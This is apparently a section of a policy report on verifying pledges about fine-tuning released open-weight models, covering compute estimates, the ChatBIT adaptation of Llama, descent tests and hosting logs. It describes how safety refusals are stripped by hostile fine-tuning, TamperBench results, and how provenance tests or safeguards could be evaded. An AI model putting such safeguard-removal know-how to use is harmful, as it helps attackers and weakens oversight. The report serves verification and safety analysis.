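Most of the mechanisms in Scher and Thiergart's report need years of research before anyone could use them. Scher and Thiergart remain hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors in a data centre can count chips and watch who goes in and out without needing a secure chip. But they assume substantial political will and some participation from the countries under inspection. A government that admitted foreign inspectors to its most valuable data centres would already have agreed to much more than any AI pledge of 2026 requires.

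## Whether a pledge about fine-tuning released models can be checked

The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer can no longer see who is using the model or spot abuse. If the developer publishes a fix, people who already have copies may not install it. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models itself.

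A state, a developer or a user could promise to limit what is done with a model after its release. A state could promise that its armed forces will not adapt the model. Any breach would take place inside a military network, and to prove it, a rival would have to show both which model the armed forces had started from and what they were using it for.

A developer could promise not to raise a model's capability after release. If the model is public, outsiders can easily use its digital fingerprint to check whether the developer has changed it. But other people can still improve their own copies, and the developer can publish a better model under a new name.

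A user who accepts a licence makes a promise to a company. If the user breaks it, the company has to discover the breach, prove it, and persuade a court with jurisdiction over that user to act.

### A day on one chip

The usual estimate of training compute is

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, a chip does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter, which gives the 6.

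Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2×10^19 FLOP. Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3×10^24 FLOP, or 150,000 times as much. The table assumes that each H100 performs 4×10^14 FLOP per second.

| Job | FLOP | One H100 | 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 4.2×10^19 | 29 hours | 18 minutes |
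| The lowest limit proposed for further training | 10^23 | 8 years | 29 days |
| Training from scratch on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3×10^24 | 500 years | 5 years |

A model this large does not fit comfortably in one chip's memory, so a developer would probably use eight chips for an afternoon. That job is far too small to detect with satellites or power meters, since hidden sites become hard to find below about 10,000 H100s.

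The limit in the middle row comes from one of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. It would forbid using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train a finished model, about 2,400 times what the fine-tuning example needs. If governments lowered the limit, they would be regulating most universities and companies that adapt models for ordinary work, and they still could not find a secret training run.

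Another proposal would require a licence for any modification that raises capability, regardless of how much computing it takes. This is closer to what governments care about, but the licensing authority would first have to learn that somebody had modified a model. Two of the proposals would also require companies that rent out chips to identify their customers. That might stop a criminal group but not an army, which can buy its own chips.

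A more ambitious project would be easier to detect. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, a million dollars buys 500,000 hours, enough for about 7×10^23 FLOP, well over the proposed limit. But 1,000 chips at a hidden site could finish the work in three weeks.

### Llama and the Chinese army

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted Meta's Llama model (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). The report drew on a June 2024 paper by six Chinese researchers, some of whom worked at two institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research body. They had fine-tuned Llama to gather intelligence and answer military questions, and called the result ChatBIT. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions.

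Meta's licence forbade military use. A company official told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised, but because the model was public, Meta had few ways of enforcing its terms. It had little chance of winning a lawsuit against a Chinese military academy and collecting damages, and it could not withdraw the model.

The researchers' use of Llama became known because they named it as their starting point in a published paper. Neither Meta nor a government monitor had caught them. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, found more cases in published papers. Researchers at AVIC, a Chinese aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, and reported that their scores in a simulation rose by about 25 to 31 per cent. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO were exploring its use in simulated battles.

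The researchers had little reason to hide any of this, because China had made no promise about Llama. If it had, they would probably have left the model's name out of their papers or not published at all. The case shows how easily an army can ignore a company's licence, but a rival would probably find it harder to detect a breach of a state's pledge than this case suggests.

The researchers may not have accepted the licence. Reuters and Cheung say that ChatBIT's base was a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. But they date that model's release to February 2023, when Meta introduced the first Llama, and Cheung also cites the research paper on that earlier model. The first Llama leaked, so if it was the base, the researchers could have obtained a copy without agreeing to any terms.

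Fine-tuning ChatBIT probably took little computation. The researchers used 100,000 records of military dialogue. If each had 500 tokens, which is only a guess, fine-tuning on all of them once would take about 3.9×10^18 FLOP, or under three hours on one H100. Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice-president, called this much data "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what the researchers had achieved.

Press reports also made ChatBIT sound better than the evidence justified. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* gave its performance as about 90 per cent of GPT-4's. According to Cheung, that figure was for Vicuna, another model based on Llama. ChatBIT had beaten Vicuna on two measures normally used for translations and summaries. Those results are weak evidence of military value, and Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do.

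### After the Llama case

Within days of the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would make Llama available for American national security work. Fortune (2024) noted that the model's licence still prohibited military use. Meta can make exceptions to its own licence, but this one made the term look more like a rule about whose military could use the model than a general rule against military AI. The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore wrote of the Llama 3 licence that enforcement "remains a challenge" (RSIS, 2025).

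Chinese military researchers have since used American models whose weights have not been published. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This technique, called distillation, requires only a model's outputs, so a pledge not to fine-tune released models would not cover it.

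The army has also tried to buy Chinese models. In a procurement notice of October 2024, it asked for models from Zhipu, now known abroad as Z.AI, that it could adapt on an office network. In another notice, of July 2026, it specified a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek for a site where personnel practise cyber attack. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) takes these records from a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. It points out that the notices show what the army wanted to buy, and that the committees identified no live operation.

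Beijing would now give up very little by promising not to adapt Llama, because good Chinese models are available. A pledge that restrained China's army would have to cover those models too, and no American company's licence applies to them.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

A verifier with access to a suspect model can test whether it is an altered version of a known one. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that needs only the model's answers. The paper cites the military use of Llama as an example of the problem it addresses.

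The tester gives the suspect model and its suspected parent the same random prompts and records the first token each produces. Prompts with an obvious continuation are useless because every model would produce the same token. Any two language models will agree some of the time, so the tester also compares the suspect model with several unrelated models. If it agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with any of the others, it is probably a descendant.

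For instance, suppose the suspect model matches its supposed parent on 60 per cent of 1,000 prompts and the closest unrelated model on 40 per cent. Chance would rarely move either figure by more than about three points, so the 20-point difference is very unlikely to be luck.

In trials on more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the real pairs of parent and descendant, and 90 to 95 per cent of the pairs it flagged were real. The models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters. Nikolić and colleagues assumed that whoever altered a model was not trying to defeat the test. They say that deliberate changes to a model's outputs could weaken the test, and they leave that problem to others.

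Even without evasion, the results could mislead an arms inspector. Suppose half the models in a trial are descendants, the test flags 85 per cent of them, and 90 per cent of its flags are correct. It must then also flag about 9 per cent of the models that are not descendants. If an inspector used it where only one model in ten was a descendant, about half the flags would be wrong.

A verifier who has the parameters themselves can do better. Training leaves some of the same structure in unrelated models, so Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, subtract this shared structure and compare what remains. In their main experiments, every descendant scored higher than every unrelated model, even after fine-tuning or compression. The method also correctly sorted ten public models into three related to Llama 2 and seven unrelated to it.

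The method requires both models to have compatible designs. It also classes distilled models as unrelated to the model whose answers they learned from. That is correct as a finding about descent, but the systems in Baptista's report would therefore pass the check. Negotiators would have to decide whether a pledge covered learning from a model's answers as well as altering its parameters.

Inspectors could sometimes identify the model that another was built on without statistical tests. Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, but it turned out to be built on a DeepSeek model. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* says the evidence was in the Rakuten model's configuration files. An army would not publish its model's configuration files or let a foreign inspector query the model. Descent tests could therefore help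 Meta catch a company selling a disguised Llama, but the US government could use them on a military model only if spies or a defector supplied a copy.

### Records kept by hosting companies

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its parameters. The customer sends training data, the company fine-tunes the model on its own computers, and the customer uses the result through the company's service. The company can keep a log of who ordered each job, what data they sent and which model it produced. It can also test the new model before making it available, or shut it down later.

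A verifier could compare these logs with payment records and the chips' running time, much as in the compute accounting that Baker and colleagues propose. This is the best evidence about fine-tuning, but it covers only customers who use such a service, and a customer with something to hide can download an open-weight model instead.

Logs also do not always show what a dataset will do to a model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which harmful training data got past hosting companies' checks. An inspector reading the same data later might miss the problem too, so a company would need to test the resulting models as well as keep logs.

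A state's pledge is hard to check because the side being inspected controls the logs. An American inspector would have to rely on a Chinese company's records of work for the Chinese army, and the army could have the work done elsewhere.

### Testing the worst case before release

A developer could instead estimate, before release, how dangerous other people could make its model. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff acted as an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. They produced a version that almost never refused a request, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

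The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all of OpenAI's biology tests but one, on which it scored one point higher. SecureBio, a non-profit, ran separate biology tests and found that the two models performed about equally. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the level it calls "High", at which a model could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisory group accepted the conclusion that the altered gpt-oss was also below that level.

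This is a much better basis for a promise than testing only the version that refuses. But the company that wanted to release the model also chose the tests, and even a sincere attempt, like any capability evaluation, can only show the minimum a model can do. OpenAI tested for two kinds of danger, using the training methods it had in 2025. Two years later, someone could train the same parameters further with better methods.

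OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss added little to the danger, because other open-weight models already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. OpenAI had not given those models the same additional training, so it was probably underestimating what they could do. The argument is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer used it, each could publish a model slightly better than the last, and open-weight models could become much more capable without any single release adding much.

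By September 2026 that level was much higher. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The developer was describing a competitor's product, and the committees wanted action against Chinese models, but according to the report, a US standards agency also rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

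### Safeguards meant to resist alteration

If safeguards could survive fine-tuning, being able to monitor the people who fine-tune models would matter less. Researchers have proposed dozens of such defences, often reporting that they withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training. But when other researchers attacked the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps, according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite.

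Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, since an attacker would also keep trying. They scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully it answered harmful requests, and counted only attacks that left general ability within 10 per cent of its original level. Every model, including the five with extra defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

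These models had at most 8 billion parameters, although Hossain and colleagues also extended the work to larger ones. The score measures whether a model will help, not how good its help is. Even so, the result makes it harder for a developer to promise credibly that a released model will keep refusing. The House committees estimated that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

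Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less of it. *TamperBench* concentrated on refusals, so its results do not settle whether this works. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data appeared to withstand a greater amount of hostile fine-tuning than any earlier study had tried. That is encouraging, but an attacker may do more fine-tuning than researchers have tried.

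OpenAI's experience was less encouraging. It had roughly halved several sets of biology data when training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Halving some datasets is a mild form of filtering, so the two results do not contradict each other. But they suggest that a developer's statement that it filtered the data is not very informative by itself. A verifier would need to know how thorough the filtering was, and then attack the finished model.

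Outside testers can download an open-weight model and try to break its safeguards, so they will probably discover a false claim about the safeguards. By then the model is already available to everyone, which is a good reason to let independent testers attack it before release.

Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens a model's safeguards unintentionally. So if an inspector found that a company's adapted model no longer refused dangerous requests, they could not conclude that the company had meant to remove the refusals. This would make a pledge that covered only deliberate removal hard to enforce.

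### Better results from unchanged parameters

People can make a released model more capable without fine-tuning it, by giving it a web browser, connecting it to other software, or letting it work longer on each problem. The parameters stay the same, so the model's fingerprint does too, and a test of descent would show only that it is the original model.

Wallace and colleagues gave the altered gpt-oss a browser because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially improved results on tests of biological risk. A browser partly offsets the benefit of filtering training data, since the model can look up some of what it never learned. Adding a browser doesn't change a model's parameters, and neither did the settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a puzzle test.

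Extra computing does not always help. OpenAI had several copies of gpt-oss answer the same biology questions and took the most common answer, but the results did not improve. In brief trials on hacking tasks, adding software around the model helped very little. The gain therefore depends on the task and on how good the tools are.

Longer reasoning can use about as much computing as fine-tuning. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 4.2×10^19 FLOP in the earlier example would let a model with 70 billion parameters write about 300 million tokens, or 30,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each, although chips usually run less efficiently when they produce text than when they train. A state that kept a promise not to fine-tune could use the same day of computing for longer reasoning instead.

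Criminals may already be attacking banks with tools built around language models. Attackers broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a freely available hacking tool that runs on a DeepSeek model. Whether or not anyone had fine-tuned that model, the tool made a general-purpose language model capable of helping to attack a bank. A pledge that covered such gains in capability would have to restrain the people who write the tools, and most of them work for neither the model's developer nor a government that had signed the pledge.
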